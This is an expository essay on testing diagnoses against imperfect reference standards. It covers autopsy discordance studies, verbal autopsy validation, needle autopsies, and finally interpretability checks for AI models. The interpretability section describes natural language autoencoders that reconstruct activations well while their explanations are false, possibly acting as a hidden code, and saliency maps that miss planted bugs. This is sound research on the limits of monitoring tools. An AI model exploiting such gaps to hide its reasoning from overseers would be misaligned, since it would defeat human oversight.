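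The omission matters most for diseases that doctors can cure. Suppose surgeons recognise appendicitis in 98 patients, who all recover, and miss it in two, who die. The autopsy record for appendicitis would then contain only missed diagnoses. Shojania and colleagues estimated a similar sensitivity for appendicitis, about 98%, from the one autopsy study that also had diagnoses for patients who went home.

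AHRQ's reviewers searched for other research that covered living patients as well as dead ones, and found enough for only five conditions. Doctors' estimated sensitivity was 96% to 98% for heart attacks and 87% to 97% for pulmonary embolism, but 45% to 90% for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Even the high figures probably overstate doctors' accuracy, because a patient whose doctors correctly rule out a heart attack counts as a success whether or not anyone finds out what was actually wrong.

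Low autopsy rates inflate such estimates further, because a case that doctors missed and no pathologist examined does not count as a miss. *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates* estimated the number of these cases for three diseases. Correcting for them lowered sensitivity from 96% to 83% for active tuberculosis, from 86% to 74% for aortic dissection and from 97% to 91% for pulmonary embolism. For tuberculosis, this implies about 16 undiscovered cases for every 100 known ones, though the plausible range for the corrected sensitivity runs from 42% to 91%. A hospital that performs few autopsies can therefore have both a misleadingly high error rate per autopsy and a misleadingly high sensitivity.

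Spectrum bias arises when the cases in a study are easier or harder than those met in practice. AHRQ notes that clinical trials select patients strictly and leave out many who have several diseases, so results in ordinary practice can be worse. Autopsy series can be too hard or too easy. Doctors send puzzling cases for autopsy, which makes a series harder, but they also send younger patients. In Podbregar's unit, patients who had an autopsy were 67 on average, and those who did not were 73. In Britton's Swedish study, doctors' confident diagnoses were wrong about twice as often in patients over 70, so a series with too few old people could make doctors look more accurate than they are. Reporting results by age and type of illness lets readers adjust for a different mix of patients.

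The mix of diseases can distort the comparison even when pathologists examine every death. Many studies report the share of clinical diagnoses that autopsies confirm. This share is a positive predictive value, so it depends on prevalence. In another of Saracci's examples, it rises from 66% to 89% for cancer only because cancer accounts for 30% of deaths instead of 10%. Saracci recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity instead.

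### When the autopsy is wrong

Pathologists cannot always say why someone died, although the discussion so far has treated the autopsy as the truth. AHRQ found that 1% to 5% of technically adequate autopsies leave the principal diagnosis uncertain. The figure varies much more between settings. Shojania and colleagues list series with 0.4% at a Danish general hospital, 25.2% for heart-surgery patients at Johns Hopkins and 46.2% for fetal deaths in Denver.

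Researchers treat unclear cases differently. Wittschieber and colleagues put the cases they could not classify, 4.1% of their Berlin sample, in class VI. Nevondo and colleagues excluded autopsies with an uncertain cause of death, so their percentages describe only deaths the pathologists could explain.

A pathologist can also reach a definite answer that is wrong. Driessen and colleagues describe a patient whose heart muscle showed signs of oxygen starvation at autopsy, but attempts to resuscitate the patient could have produced the same signs. The pancreas digests itself soon after death, and the result resembles damage from disease. Little is known about how often such mistakes happen. AHRQ found only one small study of error or disagreement in interpreting autopsies.

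Even rare autopsy errors can distort estimates of doctors' sensitivity when the disease is rare. Saracci imagines 2,000 deaths, 200 of them from lung cancer. Doctors recognised 180 of the 200, a sensitivity of 90%. Pathologists wrongly attribute 2% of the other 1,800 deaths to lung cancer, which adds 36 false cases. Doctors had also diagnosed lung cancer in two of those 36, so they now appear to have recognised 182 of 236, or 77%. Saracci's rule of thumb is that errors in the reference standard should be ten to a hundred times rarer than the disease.

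The effect on an overall error rate depends on whether doctors and pathologists make the same mistakes. Suppose doctors are wrong in 10% of cases and pathologists in 5%, independently of each other. The two disagree in three situations:

- The doctor is wrong and the pathologist is right: 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases.
- The doctor is right and the pathologist is wrong: 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%.
- Both are wrong, with different diagnoses: at most 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

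If two wrong diagnoses rarely coincide, the observed discordance is about 14.5%, nearly half as much again as the true error rate. More generally, let e be the doctors' error rate, r the pathologists' error rate and k the chance that two wrong diagnoses are the same. Then

discordance = e + r − er(1 + k).

An analyst who has estimates of r and k can solve this for e. With a discordance of 14.5%, r = 5% and k = 0, e = (0.145 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 10%.

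The formula fails if the errors are not independent. In the extreme case, the pathologists' only mistakes are accepting doctors' wrong diagnoses. They then catch only half of the doctors' errors, and the discordance is 5%. The same two error rates can therefore produce a discordance three times as high in one hospital as in another, and a low discordance may mean only that the pathologists and doctors make the same mistakes.

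Saracci suggests estimating r by having two pathologists independently interpret the notes of a third, or by having two observers attend the same autopsy and write separate conclusions. Agreement between them sets an upper limit on how closely either can match the truth, but it cannot reveal a mistake they both make.

### Pathologists who know the clinical diagnosis

The doctor and the pathologist are more likely to make the same error when the pathologist knows what the doctor thought. In Maastricht, the treating physician filled in a form with the patient's underlying diseases and the clinical cause of death. The pathologist received this form before the autopsy and could also open the hospital record. Driessen and colleagues still describe the clinical and pathological diagnoses as independent. Cabot made a similar claim in 1912 when he called the pathologist unprejudiced.

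Review bias arises when someone interprets one result while knowing the other. For example, a pathologist who expects pneumonia because the doctor diagnosed it may read an ambiguous patch of lung as pneumonia. Incorporation bias arises when the diagnosis under test becomes part of the reference standard. For example, some fatal disturbances of heart rhythm leave no visible trace, so a pathologist who finds no other cause may copy the doctor's diagnosis into the report, where it will later count as confirmation.

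Incorporation bias is a particular danger when no single test can establish the diagnosis. *Use of expert panels to define the reference standard in diagnostic research* (2013) reviews studies in which a group of experts decides each patient's final diagnosis, and warns that errors in that diagnosis can seriously bias the results. If the experts see the result of the test being evaluated, they may rely on it, and the test will then seem to agree with an independent judgement.

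Other knowledge can bias reviewers too. One study included by Shojania and colleagues compared deaths after road accidents in San Francisco, which had a specialist trauma centre, and Orange County, which sent patients to the nearest hospital. The study's researchers wanted to show that care differed between the two regions, and they knew which region each record came from. Shojania and colleagues thought the risk of bias was so great that they used only the error rate for both regions combined.

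A pathologist who doesn't know the medical history has less guidance on where to look and which tests to order. Saracci asks only that researchers specify what clinical information the pathologist had and keep it the same throughout a survey. Under a stricter arrangement, the pathologist would write a first conclusion from the body and basic history, then read the doctor's diagnosis and record any changes. The first conclusion could serve as the reference standard, and the changes would show how much the doctor's diagnosis influenced the pathologist.

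### Deciding what counts as an error

Someone has to judge whether the clinical and autopsy diagnoses differ in a way that mattered. AHRQ found only passing mention in the autopsy literature of how reproducible these judgements are. Research on similar judgements about medical error suggests that agreement between reviewers is "fair to moderate at best".

Those words usually refer to Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance:

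κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. Suppose two reviewers grade 100 cases and each places ten in class I, but only five are the same cases. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither placed in class I, so pₒ is 90%. pₑ is 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which by a common convention is moderate agreement. Both reviewers would report a class I rate of 10%, even though they disagree on 10 of the 15 cases that at least one of them placed in that class.

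Having more than one reviewer helps, but the way reviewers settle disagreements can hide how often they disagreed. In Maastricht, four intensive-care doctors reached consensus on every case. Martins and colleagues consulted a third pathologist when their two evaluators disagreed, though the senior pathologist made the final decision. If a study also publishes the reviewers' first, separate gradings, readers can see how much the error rate depends on who did the grading.

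Reviewers also know the autopsy result, so they can be subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. In 1981 the psychologist Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 75 physicians the same case history and four possible diagnoses. One group estimated the probability of each diagnosis. The other groups were told that a particular diagnosis was correct and estimated the probabilities they would have given without knowing this. Those told that an unlikely diagnosis was correct gave it a much higher probability than the first group had. In 1988 Neal Dawson, Arkes and colleagues reported hindsight bias at clinicopathologic conferences, where physicians discuss a difficult case before hearing the pathologist's answer.

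Shojania describes a case that shows why this matters for autopsies. A 45-year-old man came to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain. His mother said a kidney stone had caused him similar pain the year before. His blood tests were normal, he accidentally flushed his urine sample, and two injections of a painkiller brought significant relief. The doctor considered gallstones but sent him home with a diagnosis of kidney stones, and by morning he had died of a perforated stomach ulcer. Shojania writes that the diagnosis "almost certainly" reflected errors of reasoning, such as settling on an answer too early. The man's upper abdomen was tender, which is indeed unusual for a kidney stone. But Shojania already knew about the ulcer. A fairer test would be to give other doctors the record as it stood at discharge, mixed with records of similar patients who really had kidney stones.

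McNutt, Abrams and Hasler warn in *Diagnosing Diagnostic Mistakes* (2005) that people often confuse reducible harms with inevitable ones, and that reviewers can call too many outcomes errors. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) defines diagnostic error as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, or to communicate it to the patient. Neither this definition nor class I requires carelessness. An autopsy cannot establish negligence, because a reviewer would have to compare the doctor's conduct with what a competent colleague would have done with the same information.

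Treating every discordance as misconduct would also worsen selection bias, because a doctor who expects blame has a reason not to ask the family for an autopsy. *The evolution of postmortem investigation* lists fear of legal consequences among the reasons for the decline in autopsies. That fear may be exaggerated, since *The Persistent Value of the Autopsy*, an editorial on the AHRQ review, reports finding no malpractice action that began solely because of unexpected autopsy findings.

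### STARD and QUADAS-2

The same problems affect studies of blood tests, scans and other diagnostic methods, and medical researchers have developed two standards to deal with them. One is STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), first published in 2003 and revised in 2015. It is a checklist of what researchers should report, including how they selected patients, whether those who interpreted the reference standard knew the test result, and how they handled missing and indeterminate results. It also recommends a flow diagram that accounts for every patient, so readers can see how many never received the reference standard.

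QUADAS-2 (2011) is for people judging a finished study. It divides the risk of bias into four domains and asks the reader to rate each as low, high or unclear. For the first three, the reader also judges whether the patients, test and reference standard match the question of interest, which is where spectrum bias would show up. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2013), in *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation*, later surveyed the biases themselves. Applied to the Maastricht study, the four domains look like this:

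| Domain | Main questions | Maastricht sepsis study |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did the researchers take every eligible case or a random sample? | Yes: all 97 septic patients who died within 48 hours |
| Index test (here, the clinical diagnosis) | Did the assessors settle it without knowing the reference result? | Unclear: four doctors reconstructed it from records after death, and the methods mention no blinding |
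| Reference standard | Is it likely to be right, and did the assessors interpret it without knowing the index result? | Partly: a complete autopsy with microscopy, but the pathologist knew the clinical diagnosis |
| Flow and timing | Did every patient receive the reference standard, and soon enough? | No: only 32 of the 97 had an autopsy, generally within 24 hours |

QUADAS-2 does not combine its domains into a score, because a serious flaw in one can invalidate a study that does well in the others.

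### Whether autopsy findings improve care

A 2002 evidence review by AHRQ found no intervention study that had tested whether giving doctors autopsy findings improves their later diagnoses, although doctors have long assumed that they learn from autopsies. AHRQ therefore could not calculate whether autopsies are worth their cost as a way of reducing errors.

Driessen and colleagues cite research showing that major misdiagnoses fall as the autopsy rate rises, and take this as a sign that autopsies have educational value. Selection would produce the same pattern even if nobody learned anything, because a hospital that examines more deaths includes more of the easy cases. The El Paso project includes training for doctors, but its main outcome is the number of autopsies, so it will not show whether doctors learn from the findings either. A direct test would randomly assign departments to receive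 their autopsy findings or not, then compare their later error rates. Both groups would need to examine the same share of deaths, chosen at random, or a difference in selection could be mistaken for a difference in learning.

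## Testing cause-of-death methods on deaths with known causes

Doctors certify the cause of fewer than 40% of the world's deaths each year (Flaxman, Serina and colleagues, 2015, *Measuring causes of death in populations*). Where no doctor or pathologist is available, health workers can interview the family about the dead person's symptoms, and a physician or a computer program then infers the cause. Researchers call this verbal autopsy. They can rarely check it against real autopsies, because countries use it where autopsies are scarce. Instead, they have tested it on deaths whose causes they already knew, to see whether the interviews led to the same answers.

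### Collecting the deaths

Most earlier tests compared verbal autopsies with hospital records. In *Population Health Metrics Research Consortium gold standard verbal autopsy validation study*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2011) point out that many of the hospitals kept poor records and had few diagnostic tests, so these studies compared two imperfect guesses. Many of the studies also started from deaths in a community and traced them back to a hospital, which produced very few cases of the less common causes.

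The Population Health Metrics Research Consortium began its study in 2005 to avoid both problems. A committee of physicians chose the causes to study and the evidence each one required. Staff then searched hospitals at six sites in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania for deaths that met the criteria. To count as a heart attack at the highest level of certainty, for example, a death needed evidence such as changes on an electrocardiogram or raised heart enzymes in the preceding three months. Sudden death within six hours of characteristic chest pain qualified at a lower level if a physician had witnessed it. The consortium collected 12,542 deaths, 88% of them at the highest level. Interviewers who did not know the cause of death then questioned the families.

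The reference standard was therefore a well-documented clinical diagnosis, not an autopsy. The pooled autopsy studies imply that clinical diagnosis and autopsy agree in more than 90% of cases after correction for selection, so Murray and colleagues expect even higher agreement for deaths that meet strict criteria. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

The researchers also shortened their list of adult causes from 53 to 34. They moved causes with fewer than 15 deaths into broader categories, then merged causes that the analysis often confused, such as six causes of maternal death. Merging makes every method look more accurate, because mistaking one maternal cause for another no longer counts as an error.

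### Varying the mix of causes

The consortium chose how many deaths of each cause to look for, so its collection did not have the same mix of causes as any real population. Even a realistic mix could have misled, as Murray, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Robust metrics for assessing the performance of different verbal autopsy cause assignment*, showed with a simulation. They invented a method that assigns deaths from three causes as follows:

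| True cause | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | Assigned to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| B | 4% | 60% | 36% |
| C | 6.5% | 58.5% | 35% |

A second invented method handles B and C as the first does but recognises 80% of deaths from A, so it is clearly better. The researchers compared the two on 500 random mixes of causes. The worse method still gave the closer estimate of A's share of deaths in 32% of the mixes, of B's share in 36% and of C's share in 49%. Anyone who tested both methods on a single mix could easily have chosen the worse one.

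The consortium therefore built 500 pairs of datasets from its real cases. For each pair, it randomly assigned 75% of the deaths from each cause to a set for training algorithms and kept the other 25% for testing. It then drew a random mix of causes from an uninformative Dirichlet distribution, which makes every set of fractions that adds up to 100% equally likely, and resampled the test deaths to match that mix, using some deaths more than once. A cause might account for almost none of the deaths in one test set and over 20% in another.

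### Scoring individual deaths and totals

A researcher studying what kills smokers needs the right cause for each person, while a health ministry dividing its budget needs the right number of deaths from each cause. The consortium used a separate measure for each purpose.

Chance-corrected concordance measures accuracy on individual deaths. If there are N causes and a method recognises a share sⱼ of the deaths from cause j (its sensitivity), then

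chance-corrected concordance for cause j = (sⱼ − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

Guessing at random among N causes is right 1/N of the time and scores 0, while a perfect method scores 1. A sensitivity of 0.6 gives a score of 0.4 with three causes but 0.59 with 34, because a guess is less likely to be right by chance when there are more causes. The overall score is the plain average across causes, so a rare cause counts as much as a common one. The original paper's formula mislabelled missed deaths as true negatives, and Murray, Lozano and colleagues (2014) fixed the error in *Correction*.

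Cause-fraction accuracy measures how well a method estimates each cause's share of all deaths:

cause-fraction accuracy = 1 − Σ|true − predicted| / (2 × (1 − smallest true fraction)).

The denominator is the largest possible total error, which occurs when a method assigns every death to the rarest cause. Suppose the true fractions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a method predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The absolute errors add up to 0.4 and the largest possible total is 1.6, so the accuracy is 1 − 0.4/1.6, or 0.75.

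Random guessing scores about 0.632 on this measure when there are many causes and many deaths, as Flaxman and colleagues proved. It spreads the deaths evenly across causes, which is rarely very far from the true fractions. Flaxman and colleagues propose rescaling the measure as (accuracy − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632), which turns a score of 0.75 into 0.32.

A method can accurately estimate the share of deaths from each cause while getting many individual deaths wrong. If 14.3% of deaths are from cause A, 51.3% from B and 34.4% from C, the first hypothetical method estimates all three fractions almost perfectly but assigns only 53% of the deaths correctly. The errors cancel out because, for each cause, the method misses about as many deaths as it wrongly adds. If every death were from C, the same method would have a cause-fraction accuracy of only 0.35.

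The reverse can also happen. The program InterVA-4 correctly identified 75% of children's deaths from pneumonia, more than any other method in the consortium's tests. But it also attributed so many other deaths to pneumonia that its estimate of pneumonia's share was wrong by an average of 33 percentage points.

Flaxman and colleagues used an extreme case to show why the mix of causes in the test data must differ from the mix in the training data. They tested a rule that ignores the interview and picks causes at random in the proportions found in the training data. On the rescaled measure, it scored between 0.93 and 0.98 when the test data had the same mix, and close to zero when the mixes were random. Physicians could gain a similar unearned advantage from knowing what people in their region usually die of. Flaxman and colleagues accept that random mixes may be too harsh a test, because they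 include combinations that no real population would have.

### How physicians and algorithms scored

Lozano, Lopez and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of physician-certified verbal autopsies*, trained 24 practising physicians for three days and gave them randomly assigned interviews without telling them the known causes of death. Physicians read some interviews with everything the family recalled about medical care, including diagnoses and records, and others with this information removed.

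Murray, Lozano and colleagues (2014), in *Using verbal autopsy to measure causes of death*, compared the physicians with five algorithms. The Tariff method scores how strongly each symptom points to each cause in the training data. Random Forest combines many automatically built decision trees, and Simplified Symptom Pattern applies Bayes' theorem to groups of symptoms. InterVA-4 also uses Bayes' theorem, but its probabilities come from expert opinion. King-Lu estimates only the totals. These are the median scores for adults over the 500 test sets:

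| Method | Concordance, with recall of care | Concordance, without | Cause-fraction accuracy, with recall of care | Cause-fraction accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Symptom Pattern | 54.1% | 41.4% | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Tariff | 50.5% | 37.8% | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Random Forest | 49.2% | 37.2% | 0.769 | 0.708 |
| Physicians | 42.2% | 29.1% | 0.680 | 0.638 |
| King-Lu | n/a | n/a | 0.688 | 0.672 |
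| InterVA-4 | 23.8% | 23.4% | 0.625 | 0.611 |

Three algorithms beat the physicians on both measures. Without the family's recall of medical care, the physicians' estimates of the totals were hardly better than random guessing. For individual deaths, Simplified Symptom Pattern came first in 495 of the 500 test sets with recall of care. For the totals, Random Forest came first in 189, Tariff in 156 and Simplified Symptom Pattern in 142, so the best choice depended on the mix of causes.

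The comparison favoured the three leading algorithms because they had been trained on other deaths at the same hospitals, whereas the physicians and InterVA-4 had not. Flaxman and colleagues warn that such results may overstate performance in a different population. Some of the researchers had also helped develop the Tariff method, which they recommend for routine use.

The physicians also differed greatly in accuracy. After adjustment for the cause of death and the information available, their odds of diagnosing an adult correctly ranged from 0.65 to 1.43 times the average. Asking a second physician, and a third to settle disagreements, did not improve the results.

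Physicians still have a central role in verbal autopsy. *Physician assignment of causes of death from verbal autopsies* (Rao, Kalter and colleagues, 2026) describes a new World Health Organization manual for physician reviewers and an international recommendation to calibrate software using physicians' judgements on a sample of cases. It also cites a comparison of AI models with physicians to support combining the two. The consortium's results suggest caution, because a program that agrees closely with physicians may be repeating their mistakes.

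### Needle samples and expert panels

Minimally invasive tissue sampling, also called minimally invasive autopsy, is a cheaper way to establish a cause of death from the body. A pathologist or trained technician uses biopsy needles to take fluids and small pieces of organs, and laboratories examine them for disease and microbes. *Postmortem Interval and Diagnostic Performance of the Autopsy Methods* describes the CaDMIA project, which tested the technique against full autopsies at Maputo Central Hospital in Mozambique.

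Castillo, Martínez and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of a Minimally Invasive Autopsy for Cause of Death Determination*, report results for 112 adults. One pathologist took the needle samples, and a second performed a full autopsy immediately afterwards. A panel of experts chose a cause of death from the needle samples alone, without clinical information. At least three months later, the same panel chose a cause from the full autopsy and the clinical records.

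The needle samples yielded a diagnosis in 100 of the 112 cases, and 85 diagnoses (75.9% of all cases) matched the full autopsy at least approximately. When causes were grouped as infections, tumours and other diseases, 97 of the 100 diagnoses fell into the right group. Kappa was 0.73 when the 12 cases without a diagnosis were counted as disagreements. The technique did best when disease had spread through the body, identifying 15 of 16 cases of disseminated tuberculosis. It missed both gastrointestinal infections and matched the full autopsy exactly in only one of 11 deaths from complications of cardiovascular disease.

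Results were similar in other groups of patients. *Validity of a minimally invasive autopsy tool for cause of death determination* reports a kappa of 0.70 for 54 children in Mozambique. *Performance of the minimally invasive autopsy tool for cause of death determination*, a study of 61 deaths at an infectious diseases hospital in Manaus, reports a kappa of 0.78 for needle samples but only 0.31 for the doctors' diagnoses.

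The figures for Mozambican adults may overstate how well the technique would work elsewhere. About two-thirds of the patients had HIV, and many died of infections that had spread through the body, which are easy to detect in needle samples. The two diagnoses were also not fully independent, because the same experts made both using the same blood and spinal fluid results.

The Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance network (CHAMPS) uses needle samples and expert panels to investigate stillbirths and deaths of children under five in Africa and South Asia. Blau, Caneer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Overview and Development of the Child Health and Mortality Prevention Surveillance* that each site's panel includes clinicians, pathologists, microbiologists and public health specialists. The panel reviews the laboratory results, medical records and verbal autopsy, then agrees on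 the chain of events from the underlying cause to the immediate one. It grades the certainty of each diagnosis and records whether the decision was unanimous.

To check consistency, panels at different sites review some of the same cases. They reach "complete consensus" if they agree on every cause and the order of events, and "partial consensus" if they agree on only the underlying or the immediate cause. Blau and colleagues define both terms but report no results. The kappas above apply to CaDMIA's needle technique, not to CHAMPS panels.

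Blau and colleagues suggest using CHAMPS data to validate verbal autopsy algorithms. Such a test would avoid incorporation bias only if a panel had chosen the causes of death without seeing the interview.

### Deaths that cannot serve as test cases

Deaths with enough evidence to serve as test cases may differ from the deaths that verbal autopsy is needed for. Even in the most sophisticated hospitals, fewer than a third of deaths met the consortium's criteria, and deaths at home with no medical care could not qualify. If a method is right about 60% of the qualifying third, its accuracy across all hospital deaths could be from 20% to 87%, depending on how often it is right about the rest.

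Some causes are nearly absent from such a test because they are hard to document or rare in the hospitals chosen. The consortium found only three adult deaths from uterine cancer and one from dementia, and no child deaths from whooping cough. Patients who reach hospital may also have different symptoms from those who do not, and their families may have learned the diagnosis from a doctor.

The consortium tried to imitate deaths without medical care by removing what families recalled about the care. The physicians' concordance for adults fell from 42.2% to 29.1%, but the methods' ranking mostly stayed the same. This adjustment cannot undo how treatment changed the illness or how conversations with doctors influenced which symptoms a family noticed.

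It is unclear whether well-documented deaths are easier to diagnose. Lozano and colleagues found that physicians' odds of a correct diagnosis were 13% lower for adults whose deaths met only the less strict criteria than for those whose deaths met the stricter ones, but 36% higher for children. Deaths in the less strict group still had good records, so this comparison is weak evidence about deaths without records.

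Full autopsies would provide stronger evidence, but *Verbal Autopsy as a Tool for Defining Causes of Death*, a 2022 review, found only two studies that had compared them with verbal autopsy. One covered 316 deaths in Mozambique and concluded that verbal autopsy was inaccurate. But its researchers filled in the questionnaires from medical records and information from the treating doctors, so the study did not test interviews with families.

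In 2011, Murray and colleagues wrote that there was no way to establish the true cause of death for people who died in the community without any contact with health services. Needle sampling has made it partly possible to do so. According to *Deaths with preceding hospitalisations within 180 days in eight countries*, CHAMPS staff look for deaths in both the community and health facilities, and can take samples within 24 hours of death, or 72 hours if the body has been refrigerated. Researchers can therefore test a method on an unusual set of deaths with very reliable causes, or on a more typical set with somewhat less reliable causes. Testing it on both would show whether its accuracy depends on the kind of death.

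## Internal consistency checks and planted bugs in image classifiers

To test verbal autopsy, researchers first had to assemble a set of deaths with known causes. Interpretability researchers long had no comparable set of AI failures, so they devised checks that do not require a known cause. These checks can expose a bad method, but a method that passes them may still give wrong explanations.

### Checks that need no known cause

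If an explanation stays the same after someone replaces the weights a model learned in training with random numbers, it cannot be describing what the model learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, ran this check on an image classifier by randomising its layers one after another, starting with the last. The saliency maps from several methods hardly changed when they randomised the higher layers. These methods included guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at intermediate steps. Passing the check proves little, because a map can respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

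Another check is to remove the parts of the input that an explanation calls important and measure how much the output changes. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, note that this check wrongly treats a feature as useless if another one is enough to produce the same output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) adds that filling the gap left by a removed feature may give the model an input unlike anything in its training data. Some researchers therefore retrain the model without the feature. But if the retrained model does equally well with a different feature, this check rejects a true explanation of the original model.

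Researchers can also compare attribution methods with each other. These methods often disagree, and when they disagree about the same question, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because related methods can share a fault. Comparing explanations with human judgement measures only how plausible the explanations seem.

Developers often score labels for sparse autoencoder features with a test called fuzzing. A language model sees a label and some snippets of text with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The judge's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) compared these judges with a rule that ignores the label and only counts the marks. On stored results for 500 features of GPT-2 small, the rule scored 0.969 and the judges 0.838. The rule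 worked because the software that built the test marked an average of 3.6 tokens in snippets where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active.

Chen had given the rule the number of marks in the inactive snippets. A version without that number still beat the judges on 500 other features, scoring 0.902 to their 0.844. Chen found no sign that the judges counted marks, and did not show that published rankings of methods are wrong. But a score of 0.84 is poor evidence for a label if a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule beside every score. Shuffling the labels is another useful control. In one of Chen's tests, a model used labels to predict where features would be active in ordinary text. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when the labels were correct, and 0.013 when they were shuffled.

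### Good reconstruction from false text

Natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into text and back, can also score well for the wrong reason. Their developers first have Claude read snippets of text and guess what a model might be thinking at that point, then train both halves of the autoencoder on these guesses as a warm start. The main training that follows rewards only accurate reconstruction.

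In 2026, researchers tested how much the guesses matter, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one autoencoder from ordinary guesses and another from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖².

Here h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the autoencoders' statements about 1,000 new texts were "plausible", which in this experiment meant true of the text.

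| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After full training, the second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The main training also made the first autoencoder's statements less truthful.

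One likely reason is that a few true words carry most of the information. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make false statements. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. The false statements may also work as a code, and Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can rule this out.

In another run, the researchers added a sentence to the end of each of Claude's guesses, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The main training eliminated this sentence within the first 100 of its 780 iterations, because it was the same for every activation and so used up space without helping the reconstruction. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstruction, in which case training does not select against it.

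The experiment used a small model and little training data. Statements from Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were much more truthful, with 64% of those about themes and 24% of those about details judged plausible. But that autoencoder explained less of the variance (0.61), so a better reconstruction score does not mean that a tool's statements are more truthful. The judge compared statements with the text, not with the model's computation, so a few of the "implausible" statements could describe something the model had misread.

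### Claims that can fail a test

Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretability claim should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some intervention could prove it wrong, reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism again in other runs and on other kinds of input, and predictive if it identifies inputs on which the model will fail before anyone has tried them. Falsifiability matters most for repairing a known fault, reproducibility for finding bad reasoning behind a correct answer, and predictiveness for anticipating new failures.

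Features from sparse autoencoders often don't give precise control over a model's behaviour. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, or affect the intended behaviour on only some inputs. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

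None of the four families of methods the researchers rate meets all three requirements. Attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each word, meet none. Probing, which trains a small classifier to read a concept from activations, comes closest, as they consider it reproducible and possibly also falsifiable and predictive. These ratings are their own judgements. They do credit one method with a practical success. Experts improved a model's arthritis grades by correcting the medical concepts it had to identify in knee X-rays before grading.

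Unlike a reconstruction score, a claim that meets these requirements can be shown to be wrong about the model's behaviour. But a developer cannot use the requirements to determine how often a method's claims are right. That takes many cases with known answers, which researchers began to create by planting the causes themselves.

### Bugs in data, models and inputs

Randomising the weights was one of several bugs that Adebayo and colleagues planted in 2020. They tested attribution methods on three kinds of bug: those in the training data, those in the model and those in the inputs the model receives after training.

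To create one data bug, the team pasted every bird onto a photograph of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A classifier trained on these images correctly labelled 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them. The team then compared the saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the background. They used the structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. With a second ideal map, all 15 scored at least 0.78. But the team had weighted this map by the attributions for the empty background, so it was partly derived from the methods under test, which is a form of incorporation bias.

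For another data bug, they flipped 10% of the training labels. The map for a mislabelled image was very similar to the map from a model that had learned the correct label (similarity of 0.73 to 0.99). A saliency map describes the input, not the training labels, so it may be faithful without revealing the bug.

To test unsuitable inputs, the team gave pictures of clothing to a classifier trained on handwritten digits. The gradient maps looked moderately similar to those from a classifier trained on clothing (0.70), but their pixel rankings had almost no correlation (0.001). Someone judging the maps by eye could easily miss the difference.

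Finally, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the classifier was ready for customers. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier, 2 for one that relied on backgrounds and 1 for one trained on wrong labels. People rejected the last one mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. For the classifier that relied on backgrounds, most said the map did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the classifier.

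### Forcing a classifier to use the planted feature

Zhou and colleagues found that the bird-and-dog experiment did not establish the reference standard it used to judge maps. A classifier trained on those images could reach high accuracy using the background alone or the animal alone. Its success on empty backgrounds therefore showed only that it could use them, not that a map highlighting the dog was wrong.

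To fix this, they made the original content useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. They then altered the images to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image with a positive label. A classifier that ignores the alteration can be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time on average. With r = 0.5, the bird carries no information about the label, so a classifier with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark.

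The team trained 100 classifiers in this way, with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, a correct map should place nearly all of its attribution in the altered region:

attribution share = Σ|sᵢ| over the altered region / Σ|sᵢ| over the whole image,

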